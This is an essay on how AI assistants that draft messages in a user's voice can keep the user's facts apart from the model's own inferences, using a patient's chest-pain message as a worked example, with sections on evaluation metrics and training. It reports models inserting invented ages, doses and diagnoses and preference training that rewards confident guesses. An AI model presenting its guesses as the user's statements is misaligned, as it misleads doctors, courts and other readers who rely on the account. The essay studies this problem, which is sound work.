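If people obey a ban on AI drafting, it keeps a model's inferences out of the document, but if they break it, the ban doesn't help readers tell those inferences from the user's facts. A ban suits a trial witness whose solicitor can take notes and write the statement without AI. It works poorly for someone who writes badly and can't afford a solicitor. If that person secretly uses an assistant, the judge is worse off than with an honest notice that AI was used.

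Only the last rule lets a reader separate account from inference claim by claim, and the reader needs both the person's own text and the model's draft to do so. The term "first draft" obscures this requirement because it meant the witness's own text in *Godwin* but means the model's text in California. Someone who keeps only the model's version of the chest-pain message will have "since March" but not the user's original wording, "maybe since spring".

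*R v Gibson*, the criminal case in which a police officer used Copilot, shows how an original account lets a court check whether AI invented a fact. Dolan and Hill report that the sentencing judge relied on only a few facts from the victim statement, such as the attacker's balaclava and the victim's fear that he meant to kill her. The victim had described both in her police interview. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that the AI had not invented them and left the sentence unchanged.

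Comparing the account with the draft takes time, but English courts already accept a similar burden for translations. When a witness gives a statement in a foreign language, the court receives a certified translation, and the original should also be available so that the other side can check any sentence it doubts without having to check them all.

None of these court and police rules covers a patient's message to a doctor, and the doctor's own rule, the SOAP format, makes the problem worse. When an assistant writes "exertional angina" in the patient's voice, a doctor who follows the format will correctly record it as something the patient reported.

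## What an assistant should do when it drafts

An assistant is better placed than a doctor to keep its own guesses out of a patient's record, because it has the user's account while drafting and can still ask the user questions. A sensible procedure is to separate the user's facts from the assistant's inferences, then ask about the gaps that matter. In the draft, the assistant would leave a visible blank where the user doesn't know the answer and keep the user's words where the wording is evidence. It would put its inferences in a note outside the draft and tell the user what it added.

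### The procedure on the chest-pain example

Sorting has to come before any prose, while the user's words and the model's guesses are still separate. The assistant first lists what the account states, what a doctor might still want to know, and who could supply it:

| In the account | What a doctor might still want | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| A tight feeling, "mostly on the stairs" | Whether it also comes on at rest | Asks |
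| "Maybe since spring" | Little more, for a first message | Keeps the words |
| "Something with his heart" | What it was, and the father's age at the time | Asks |
| "The water tablets" | The name, and when the user stopped | Asks |
| "They made me dizzy" | A blood pressure reading | Leaves it to the doctor |
| Nothing | A diagnosis | Leaves it to the doctor |

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the reader does. Let p be the chance that it will, b the benefit if it does, and c the cost to the user of answering. The assistant should ask when

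p × b > c

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but comparing them is often easy. A family doctor would do the same examination whether the answer was April or May, so p is close to zero for the question about the month. Tightness at rest could turn a routine appointment into an emergency, so the assistant should ask about that first.

The questions also shouldn't contain the model's guesses. "Was it furosemide?" invites a yes from someone who half remembers a long name, and the experiment with the robbery video showed how easily leading questions put false details into people's memories. The assistant could ask instead:

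> 1. Does the tightness ever come on when you're resting? Do you have it now?
> 2. What name is on the box of water tablets, and when did you stop taking them?
> 3. What do you know about your dad's heart trouble, and how old was he when it started?
>
> "Don't know" is fine for any of these.

Suppose the user replies:

> Not when I'm sitting, and not now. Chucked the box. Stopped three weeks ago. Dad was about 50 I think, mum would know what it was.

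These answers become part of the account, since the user gave them before any drafting. The assistant then writes:

> I've had a tight feeling in my chest, maybe since spring, mostly on the stairs I think. It doesn't come on when I'm sitting. My dad had something with his heart from about the age of 50, I think. [Ask Mum what it was, or delete this.] Three weeks ago I stopped taking my water tablets because they made me dizzy. They were [name of tablets: your pharmacy can tell you]. Please could you let me know whether I need an appointment?

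The question was about resting, but the user answered about sitting, so the draft uses "sitting". Some people get chest tightness when they lie down, and this user hasn't ruled that out. The assistant should be equally careful with the wording of all symptoms, hedges, reasons and other people's spoken words. It can freely change spelling and punctuation, and it can reorder sentences unless their order indicates what happened first.

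The brackets mark facts that the user could still find out. If the user sends the message without filling them in, the doctor sees what is missing and can look up the prescription. A wrong guess would give the doctor no reason to look. Software could refuse to send a message with an empty bracket, but some users would then type a guess to get past it, so the software must also accept "I don't know" as an answer. Axon's Draft One leaves gaps for police officers to fill in for much the same reason.

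The user also gets a note, which stays in the chat:

> Chest tightness on the stairs is sometimes angina, and dizziness on water tablets is sometimes low blood pressure. I left both explanations out of your message because they are guesses. If the tightness comes on at rest or doesn't ease when you stop, you should call an ambulance instead of waiting for a reply. You should also ask a pharmacist today whether it's safe to be off the tablets. I added the question about an appointment, which you can change if you want something else.

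The doctor can guess angina without help, but the user needs to know about the guess because it affects how long they are willing to wait. The note doesn't mention furosemide, since the user might copy the name into the bracket. Mentioning angina carries a similar risk, because people often remember a chatbot's ideas as their own. Showing the note only after the user has answered the questions at least keeps it from influencing the answers.

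If the user wants the message to mention angina anyway, the assistant should attribute the suggestion in the same sentence.

### When an inference can go in unmarked

A draft that excluded or marked every inference would be tiresome to read. A user who writes that their flight from Heathrow was late won't mind if the complaint says "London Heathrow". Three rules look reasonable at first. An assistant might leave an inference unmarked if the user's account entails it, if the user can check it, or if it would do no harm if wrong.

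Each rule fails somewhere:

| Account | What the assistant adds | Entailed? | Checkable by the user? | Harmless if wrong? | Acceptable unmarked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped the water tablets" | "I used to take water tablets" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "My flight from Heathrow" | "London Heathrow" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I started work on 3 March and my last benefit payment came on 28 March" | "I was paid benefit after I started work" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
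| "The water tablets" | "Furosemide" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Maybe since spring", to a family doctor | "Since March" | No | Yes, perhaps | Apparently | No |
| "I was born in June 1948 and today is 5 December 2026, but I can't work out how old I am", to a memory clinic | "I am 78" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The entailment rule wrongly excludes "London" and wrongly admits the sentence about benefits. That sentence must be true if the user's account is, but it sounds like an admission of overpayment. Many benefits are paid in arrears, so the money that arrived on 28 March could cover February. An account can also entail things the user hasn't noticed, and the assistant should point these out before the user signs a letter to a benefits office.

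Checkability is the weakest of the three, because a user who can look at the box may not. An empty bracket gives them more reason to look than a finished sentence does.

Harm depends on who reads the draft, and drafts get passed on to other readers. Whether the tightness began in March or May matters little to a family doctor. But if the user took out health insurance on 1 April and the insurer later obtains the doctor's notes, "since March" dates the tightness to before the policy, which "maybe since spring" does not.

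All three rules fail in the memory clinic case. The patient's age follows from the account, anyone can check it, and a mistake would do no harm because the clinic already has the date of birth. But including the age makes it look as if the patient knows it, when being unable to work it out is the symptom the clinic needs to know about.

A better test is to imagine putting the user's own words back. If no likely reader would then act differently, the inference can stay unmarked. "London Heathrow" and "I used to take water tablets" pass. The other four fail, because the benefits office, the doctor, the insurer or the memory clinic might act differently on the original words. The model has to predict who will read the draft and what they will do, and it will sometimes be wrong. When the assistant can't tell whether a reader would act differently, it can keep the user's wording.

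### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request to "make this sound professional" creates such a situation because it doesn't specify what to do about a missing drug name.

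Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty means being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. An assistant could meet that standard by telling the user in the chat that "furosemide" was a guess, and still draft a letter that misleads the doctor. When it drafts a document, an assistant has to be honest with the expert reader as well as the user.

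Drafting carefully includes following relevant professional norms and producing work that people can rely on. In a trial witness statement for an English commercial court, an assistant following those norms would leave out a drug name it had guessed, even if the user liked it.

OpenAI's guidance on assumptions supports asking questions. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version still has the model seek clarification as needed, and also warns it not to act as though users had already made a choice that it only expects them to make. That warning concerns decisions, but the same reasoning applies to facts such as "since March", which is a prediction of what the user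 might say if asked, written as though they had said it.

Of the principles Mowshowitz describes, "Control and communicate side effects" comes closest to covering unrequested changes. OpenAI has moved it to a level where users can explicitly override it. If a user asks only for better prose and the assistant adds a diagnosis to the letter, that is arguably a side effect, and under this principle the assistant would at least tell the user about it.

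Even a fact the user supplied may not belong in a draft that someone else will read. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the new examples, in which a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model must leave out a pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation.

The chest-pain example is harder when the assistant remembers earlier conversations. Suppose the user mentioned furosemide in a chat last May. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance on context as saying that the model should use what it knows about the user "silently or naturally" when possible. That works well for restaurant suggestions, but in a letter to a doctor, a drug name that the assistant silently takes from the May chat could be out of date, and the user may not realise where it came from. The assistant should say when the user mentioned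 the drug and ask whether it is the one they stopped.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples don't help a model with difficult cases, because several principles already settle the answers. The pregnancy example seems open to this criticism, since privacy and common sense support the same answer. A worked example about a missing drug name would be more useful, because faithfulness to the account conflicts with the user's wish for a professional letter.

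Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Its January 2026 announcement of a new version describes a section on the "high standards of honesty" Anthropic wants Claude to hold. Anthropic also has more specific guidelines, which it wants Claude to put ahead of general helpfulness as long as they don't conflict with the constitution. A rule about drafting in a user's voice would fit well among these guidelines, where it could cover dates, drug names and hedges in detail.

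Published standards are aims that models can fall short of. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The case for polishing

A customer who complains to a bank wants the money back. The bank has lawyers who will argue its side as strongly as they can, and nobody expects a complaint to be neutral. If other customers' assistants write bolder letters, an assistant that is careful about where each detail came from could leave its user worse off. Shin and colleagues found evidence that polished complaints do better, both in experiments and in an analysis of real complaints.

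The experiments changed only the writing, though, and the drafting procedure lets an assistant improve the writing as much as it can. The assistant can also argue the user's case, with demands such as "You took the £40 twice, so please refund one payment." That demand is based on what the user reported, so the assistant can make it as firmly as the user likes. It can put the strongest point first and suggest leaving out a weak one.

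The result from real complaints is harder to interpret, because some of those models may have added details as well as improving the prose, and added details may also persuade. A letter that calls a clerk "dismissive and hostile" could easily do better than one that says he was "a bit short with me". The procedure rules out that advantage, and some users will do worse as a result. That is a real drawback, but without the procedure, a customer could win a refund through an accusation they never made and may have to defend.

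Marks in a document can also lower an expert's opinion of the person who sends it. The witnesses in *Godwin v Godwin* who disclosed help from ChatGPT might have done better not to mention it. This objection is largely right about a general notice that AI helped, since the notice gives the reader a reason for suspicion without showing which statements to doubt.

The revised message to the doctor avoids most of this problem because the assistant's inferences are in a note that the doctor never sees, so the message needs no marks. A user who includes an attributed guess about angina takes a small risk that the doctor will think less of them. A user who can't name their own tablets may look careless too, but the doctor needs to know that the name is missing. Where a court requires people to disclose AI use, they have to accept the consequences, and a saved copy of the account is their best answer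 to any suspicion.

The case for an assistant polishing a user's writing is strongest when the user finds writing difficult, for example because they have dyslexia, are writing in a second language or left school early. Their messages compete for attention with better-written ones, and presentation can affect whether a patient's own physician replies. Telling these users to keep their own words could leave them at the same disadvantage.

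But the assistant can fix most of what makes such a message hard to read without losing evidence. If a user types "tite feelin in chest wen i go up stares", the assistant can write "I get a tight feeling in my chest when I go up the stairs", add a greeting, and lose nothing a doctor could use. Added claims are also riskier for these users, who may find them harder to notice. Someone who has never seen the phrase "orthostatic hypotension" can't tell whether it describes what happened to them. The assistant can help them catch mistakes by using short sentences and familiar words, and by reading the draft aloud.

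The questions are a heavier burden for people who find writing difficult, so the objection still partly holds. Answering three typed questions may take a fluent writer one minute and someone else twenty. It helps to let people answer aloud and to ask only the most important question. If someone writes in another language, the assistant can attach the original to the translation, as English courts require for witness statements. Some people's accounts will still be too unclear, and those people need someone to sit down with them.

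### Whether clinical prose is easier to interpret

Keeping a patient's words could lead to worse care if the doctor, or software the doctor uses, interprets clinical language more accurately than ordinary speech. There is good evidence that some models do. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, and had a model retell each one in three ways. One version used clinical prose. The other two were in the patient's voice, one focusing on money and work and the other on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate check confirmed that each version kept the original facts.

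Twelve open models then answered the questions, and every one did worse with the patients' versions. Their average error rate rose from 36.5% to 46.2%. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," which was written as "no hallucinations" in the clinical version. Eight of 11 models gave the correct diagnosis for the clinical version, but eight of 11 answered the patient's version with a diagnosis of Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations.

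The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows average accuracy for the 11 models that could carry out all of them:

| What the model did | Clinical version | Patients' versions | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Followed an instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Rewrote the case as clinical prose, then answered from that | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
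| Filled in a form with fixed fields, then answered from that | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Answered from the original together with the form | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |

Rewriting halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. The form also narrowed the gap, but only because it lowered accuracy more on the clinical version than on the patients' versions.

These results support using clinical wording but not adding clinical content. The models were told to add nothing and suggest no diagnosis, but they added details anyway. Of the rewrites of patients' versions, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, and half of those ages were off by about eight years or more. Between 19% and 29% of rewrites, depending on the voice, contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the original. In a checked sample, each medically relevant addition lowered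 the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. The share of rewrites with invented values varied widely by model, from 5% to 39%.

The patients' versions were also unlike the chest-pain account. They were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and full of imagery, and a model wrote them with settings that allowed more variation, which may explain part of the gap. The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, although the gap was no smaller for the bigger models tested. Real doctors, who hear patients' own words all day, may have no such trouble.

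Even if the gap is as large in practice, the patient's assistant doesn't have to close it, because a clinic's software can rewrite an incoming message for its own use and keep the original on the doctor's screen. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's narrative visible and limiting the rewrite to values in the source, and they warn that a rewrite must not replace the patient's words in a medical record. If the patient's assistant rewrites the message and sends only the result, the clinic can't check it against what the patient wrote.

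A patient who knows that the clinic uses such software could add a clinical summary below the message, under its own heading. In the chest-pain example, it could say "chest tightness, mostly on climbing stairs; onset uncertain, possibly spring; stopped diuretic three weeks ago because of dizziness; name of drug unknown". This uses the terms the software handles best without mentioning angina, furosemide or blood pressure.

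## How to test whether a draft keeps the two apart

To test whether a draft keeps the user's facts and the model's inferences apart, you need the user's account, the draft split into single claims, a key that gives each claim's source, and a score. An accuracy test can't show whether the two are kept apart, because a correct guess passes even if the draft presents it as the user's fact.

Splitting the draft into claims matters because one sentence can mix the user's facts with the model's inferences. "I have had exertional angina since March" makes three claims, and only the one about exertion came from the user. The program that splits the draft must also keep the wording of each claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong or contradictory. A model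 that changed "orthostatic hypotension" to "dizziness" would erase the change the test is meant to detect. The prompt allows at most ten claims, which is enough for the chest-pain draft but not for a three-page witness statement.

The answer key has to come from the account. A human expert's version of the document is a poor substitute. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Extracting the facts from transcripts worked much better. In consultations that the researchers had written themselves, a model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed.

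The closest existing design is in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests answers about places that models write from a short brief. It sorts each claim by whether it came from the brief or from outside knowledge, and then by whether it is right. Outside knowledge counts as "recall" if it is right and "hallucination" if it is wrong. A key for drafting should put both in one category, "added by the model", because the doctor needs the same mark on "furosemide" whether or not the guess is right.

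### Scoring the chest-pain draft

Suppose an assistant marks four of the seven claims as its own. It is right about angina, furosemide and orthostatic hypotension, but wrong about exertion, which the user reported. It leaves March and coronary artery disease unmarked. *Precision* is the share of its marks that are correct, *recall* is the share of the inferences that it marked, and *F1* combines them so that a low value of either pulls the score down:

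Precision = 3 / 4 = 0.75

Recall = 3 / 5 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

An assistant that marked all seven claims would get a precision of 5/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.83. It would beat the first assistant while telling the doctor nothing. The solution is to calculate a second F1 for the user's facts, counting every unmarked claim as one that the assistant credits to the user. The average of the two is called *macro-F1*:

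| Claims marked | Accuracy | F1 for inferences | F1 for user's facts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, three of them correctly | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| All seven | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Only macro-F1 ranks the first assistant highest. An assistant can score well on accuracy, the share of all claims labeled correctly, by giving every claim the more common label. In a draft with 19 user-supplied facts and one inference, an assistant that marked nothing as an inference would be 95% accurate.

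The same thing happens with real data. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could judge whether 320 answers stuck to a source document. Human raters had found that about 79% of the answers did. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but it approved nearly everything. Its published scores imply that it caught only 10 of the 68 answers that strayed from the source. GPT-5 caught 46 of them but also rejected 69 good answers, so its accuracy was only 71.6%. The researchers chose two judges by macro-F1, and GPT-5 was one of them.

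A draft can score high for marking and still not be useful, because an assistant that copied the account word for word or wrote a single vague line would have no inferences to mark. Cheng and colleagues disqualify answers that stay within the source but don't do what the user asked, such as replying that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell. A drafting test needs a similar check, plus a count of how many facts from the account appear in the draft. It also needs some long, disordered accounts, because a copy of two rambling pages is not a good message to a doctor, even though a near-copy of the three sentences about chest pain is.

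Macro-F1 counts a missed "March" as heavily as a missed "angina". Weighting claims by importance would fix that if graders could agree on the weights. Fox and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two models that graded the importance of the same clinical details without guidance reached only 0.18. With a written rubric, agreement between two models rose to 0.66, but the researchers had also changed the pair of models and the details they graded.

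### Three ways to run the test

The easiest test is to check each claim in the draft against the user's account. A person or a model looks for "furosemide" in the account, finds only "the water tablets", and marks the drug name as an inference. This method produced the key for the chest-pain example.

Another test is to change one fact in the user's account and compare the drafts. If the user writes "Dad had a leaking heart valve" and the draft still says "coronary artery disease", the model has overridden the account. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) similarly uses test sentences that differ only in the answer and in whether a user or a document asserts it.

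Testing a model on paired cases can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in single cases. The dataset Wu and colleagues used for their study of rewording has two versions of a table or figure for each scientific claim, one that supports the claim and one altered to refute it. A small model, InternVL3-2B, had a respectable F1 of 0.66 on single cases but got both halves right in only 4% of the pairs, because it usually answered "supported" for either version. The best model on pairs, Qwen3-VL-32B, got both right in 62%.

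The most useful pair of accounts for testing drafts differs only in who supplied a fact, the user or the model. For example, one account says "I stopped the water tablets" and the other says "I stopped my furosemide". If both drafts say "I discontinued furosemide", a reader can't tell which user named the drug. Models vary from one run to the next, so the tester needs several drafts from each account. A draft can also reflect a change in the account and still contain a guess. If the tester changes "spring" to "autumn" and the new draft says "since September", the model has used the account but has again invented a month.

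The remaining design measures separability directly by giving expert readers only the draft and asking them to sort its claims into what the user said and what the assistant added. Experts should finish sorting before they see the account. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) hid the source while people judged whether a text was clear, because readers who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the text. Some of the drafts should also come from patients who have a diagnosis. Otherwise doctors could score well by assuming that every technical term came from the assistant.

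Each design misses something:

| Problem | Checking against the account | Changing one fact | Experts sorting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Furosemide" has no mark | Found | Found, if the tester varies the drug | Found, if experts credit it to the user |
| The draft leaves out the tight feeling | Found only by also checking the account against the draft | Found, if the tester varies the symptom | Missed |
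| The draft has marks, but readers overlook them | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The user copied "angina" from another chatbot | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Experts who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than a doctor with forty messages to answer, so their results are likely to be a best case. No test design will detect the copied "angina", because the word is in the user's account and the answer key will list it as the user's word.

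### Attribution, faithfulness and citation scores

Rashkin and colleagues proposed a related standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to [the source], [the statement]". A listener would reject "According to the account, the user has angina", so using this standard would catch the inferences in the chest-pain draft.

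However, the standard deliberately allows some inferences. For example, it allows the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, because a reader can work this out from his date of birth and the release date. It would therefore accept "I was paid benefit after I started work", the sentence from the earlier example that follows from the user's dates but sounds like an admission. The standard also gives one verdict for a whole text, so a draft with five inferences fails in the same way as a draft with one.

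The scores in that paper are now mainly of historical interest. Among news summaries that annotators could interpret, 99.4% were fully attributable when the system copied sentences from the article and 87.2% when it wrote its own. The figure for highlights written by journalists was 54.1%. Because copying scored highest, a drafting test can't use attribution alone. The journalists' score is another reason not to build a key from what a human wrote.

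In research on summaries, *faithfulness* means that a summary contains only what its source supports, which is much the same as attribution. One current benchmark, FACTS Grounding, tests this by giving a model a document and telling it to use nothing else. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark, the top score was 83.6%. Cheng and colleagues later replaced the judges, and in December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. In March 2026 a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, reported GPT-5.2 in first place with 76.17%. The lower scores don't show that models got worse, because the judges changed. The scores probably overstate how faithful models are when drafting, since someone who asks for a professional letter rarely tells the assistant not to use outside knowledge.

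Citation benchmarks check whether a linked page supports the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web links. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims that the linked page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method may slightly exaggerate the problem, because it applies a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to support.

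A model can also give good answers without relying on the sources it cites. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores for answering scientific questions, but its citation faithfulness was 0.417, compared with 0.758 for a system designed to stick to its documents. The paper concludes that the leading models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. The word "furosemide" in the chest-pain draft likewise comes from the model's training.

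### How a cited answer can hide an inference

Many scoring rules count inferred claims as supported. The grading prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, counts "reasonable inferences" as grounded even if no sentence in the source states them. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells its judge to be generous and accept a claim that a document "entails or implies". A judge following either rule could accept "orthostatic hypotension" as supported by "they made me dizzy". *RankJudge* also has the judge ignore hedges, so a draft that dropped "maybe" might score no lower.

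These rules suit a chatbot that answers questions about a document, because the person asking wants the inference, but they don't suit a statement in someone else's name. When Vachhani and colleagues checked the same clinical notes under both kinds of rule, the results differed almost fourfold.

A link doesn't prove where a claim came from either. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss traced the workings of a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. An assistant could write "furosemide" from general knowledge and link it to "the water tablets" afterwards, so a test should give credit for labelling the link "inferred", not for the link alone.

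### What automated judges miss

Checking thousands of drafts by hand costs too much for most developers, so they use a language model to judge them. These judges make mistakes even on narrow questions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on whether a source supports a claim. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the margins of error overlapped so much that no judge was clearly the best.

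Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than added or altered content. Fox and colleagues, who also ran the audit of AI scribes, built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. They ran eight versions of a judge on nearly all the pairs and counted how often it scored the flawed note below the good one, with half credit for ties. Guessing would get 50%. The judges got 79% to 94% for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

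The researchers' explanation is that an addition gives the judge text to object to, while an omission does not. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and optimising the prompt automatically all failed to produce a usable detector. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one is in the note. For the chest-pain draft, it would answer questions such as "Does the draft say that the chest feels tight?"

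| Method | Notes with an omission that it caught | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the judges that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate calls to list the facts and check them | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call with instructions to do both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate calls cost about $0.45 a note and identify the missing fact, while the single call costs about $0.05 and returns only a score. The list accounted for roughly a third of the improvement over an ordinary judge, and the yes-or-no answer for each fact accounted for the rest. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was missing caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions in one part of the data. Averaging the same answers caught only 7.6%, with the same number of false alarms, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. A drafting test that reports only an average could hide a single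 dangerous inference in the same way.

Even the better method misses most omissions, and it almost always fails when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere. The single call caught 4 of 57 such cases and the separate calls caught none. Both methods caught more omissions on real notes from commercial scribes, but they also flagged 22% and 44% of the notes that the earlier audit had cleared, so a developer would have to reset the thresholds using real drafts. The score from the separate calls was also poor at detecting additions, at 66%, so a drafting test needs one judge for additions and another for omissions.

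The good results for additions may not fully apply to model inferences. The additions in this benchmark were errors, and a judge may not flag "furosemide" if it is a sensible reading of "the water tablets".

### What human annotators disagree about

Developers usually check an automated judge against people, but people don't always agree either. Wu and colleagues had four language researchers from their own team decide whether a model's rewrites of scientific claims kept the original meaning. Across 282 claims, they answered yes 81.8% of the time. On the 109 claims that two people rated, they agreed in 78.9% of cases, which sounds good until one allows for chance. Two people who each say yes 83% of the time, as they did on these claims, would agree on about 71.8% of claims even if they answered at random:

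κ = (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.25

Gwet's AC1, a different statistic that is more reliable when one answer is much more common, was 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that the annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. One annotator found a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They rated partly different claims, but that probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gap.

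The instructions for such a task have to fit its purpose. In this study, adding "approximately" to a number counted as a change of meaning, but turning "consistently outperforms" into "arguably outperforms" did not. In a message to a doctor, dropping a "maybe" has to count as a change of meaning. A narrower question may also help. When Rashkin and colleagues asked whether a source supported everything in a text, annotators' agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, although the two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

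Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, applied a narrow question of this kind to police video. Four AI systems processed 27 British body-camera recordings, totaling 118 minutes, and listed events such as handcuffing or a search. For each event, a judge model assessed whether it was visible or audible in the recording. The share of unsupported events ranged from 13.6% for the researchers' own system to 29.5% for the worst. A system could lower that share by reporting fewer events, so the paper also reports an F1 score for how well each system found the events that did happen. It keeps the scores separate because a combined score would let accurate transcription hide unsupported events.

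The paper uses "supported" to mean "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened". A drafting test likewise needs to check whether a statement matches what the user supplied, not whether it is true, because users can supply false information.

Mustafa and Husain compared their judge with human labels on 100 events. It agreed on 96, with a kappa of 0.90. But only 25 of those events were unsupported, and the judge accepted one of them. With so few cases, the true rate of such mistakes could be almost 20%. If a judge catches every inference in a sample of n, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 3/n. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, a developer would need to label about 300 inferences by hand, or 60 drafts like the one about chest pain.

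## How models could be trained to keep the two apart

A test that scores drafts can also help train the assistant that writes them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would choose. Further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

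### Why ordinary training may work against separability

A rater who compares two drafts may never check them line by line against the account. "I discontinued furosemide" sounds more professional than "I stopped the water tablets", and the rater can't look at the user's tablet box. Even a slight preference for the guess could become a strong habit. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the guess, and let k be how firmly training holds the model near its starting point. In the standard theory of preference training, the model ends up with these odds of writing the guess:

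new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/k)

If the model starts at even odds, 60% of raters prefer "furosemide" and k is 0.1 (a common setting), the new odds of the model writing it are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Real training stops short of this limit.

Nobody seems to have tested this on drafts, so it is only a hypothesis. The nearest evidence is about hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters disliked expressions of doubt, though they did not especially like expressions of certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models rated answers higher when those scores were high. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested rated a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

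The bias can also run the other way. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an image-reading model that wrote "seems to be" about four times as often after training on another language model's preferences. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which judge supplies the preferences. All four studies concern a model's doubts about its own answers, and training may have a different effect on how a model reports a user's doubts, such as "maybe since spring".

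### GenProve

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) is the most developed attempt to train a model to show its sources while it writes. The model was trained to answer questions from a set of documents and to attach links to every sentence of the answer. Each link names a document and a sentence in it, and labels the relation as quotation, compression or inference. Inference here covers any conclusion that the source supports.

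The training data, ReFInE, builds on an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed links between claims in the answers and sentences in the documents. Three annotators then removed faulty examples, and three experts checked that the cited sentences supported each claim and that the relation between them was labelled correctly. ReFInE has 12,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. Answers average nearly eight links, most of them quotations.

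In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce reference answers, links included. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p(Aᵢ | Qᵢ, Dᵢ; θ)

where Qᵢ is the question in example i, Dᵢ its documents and Aᵢ the reference answer. The loss L is small when the model gives the reference answers a high probability.

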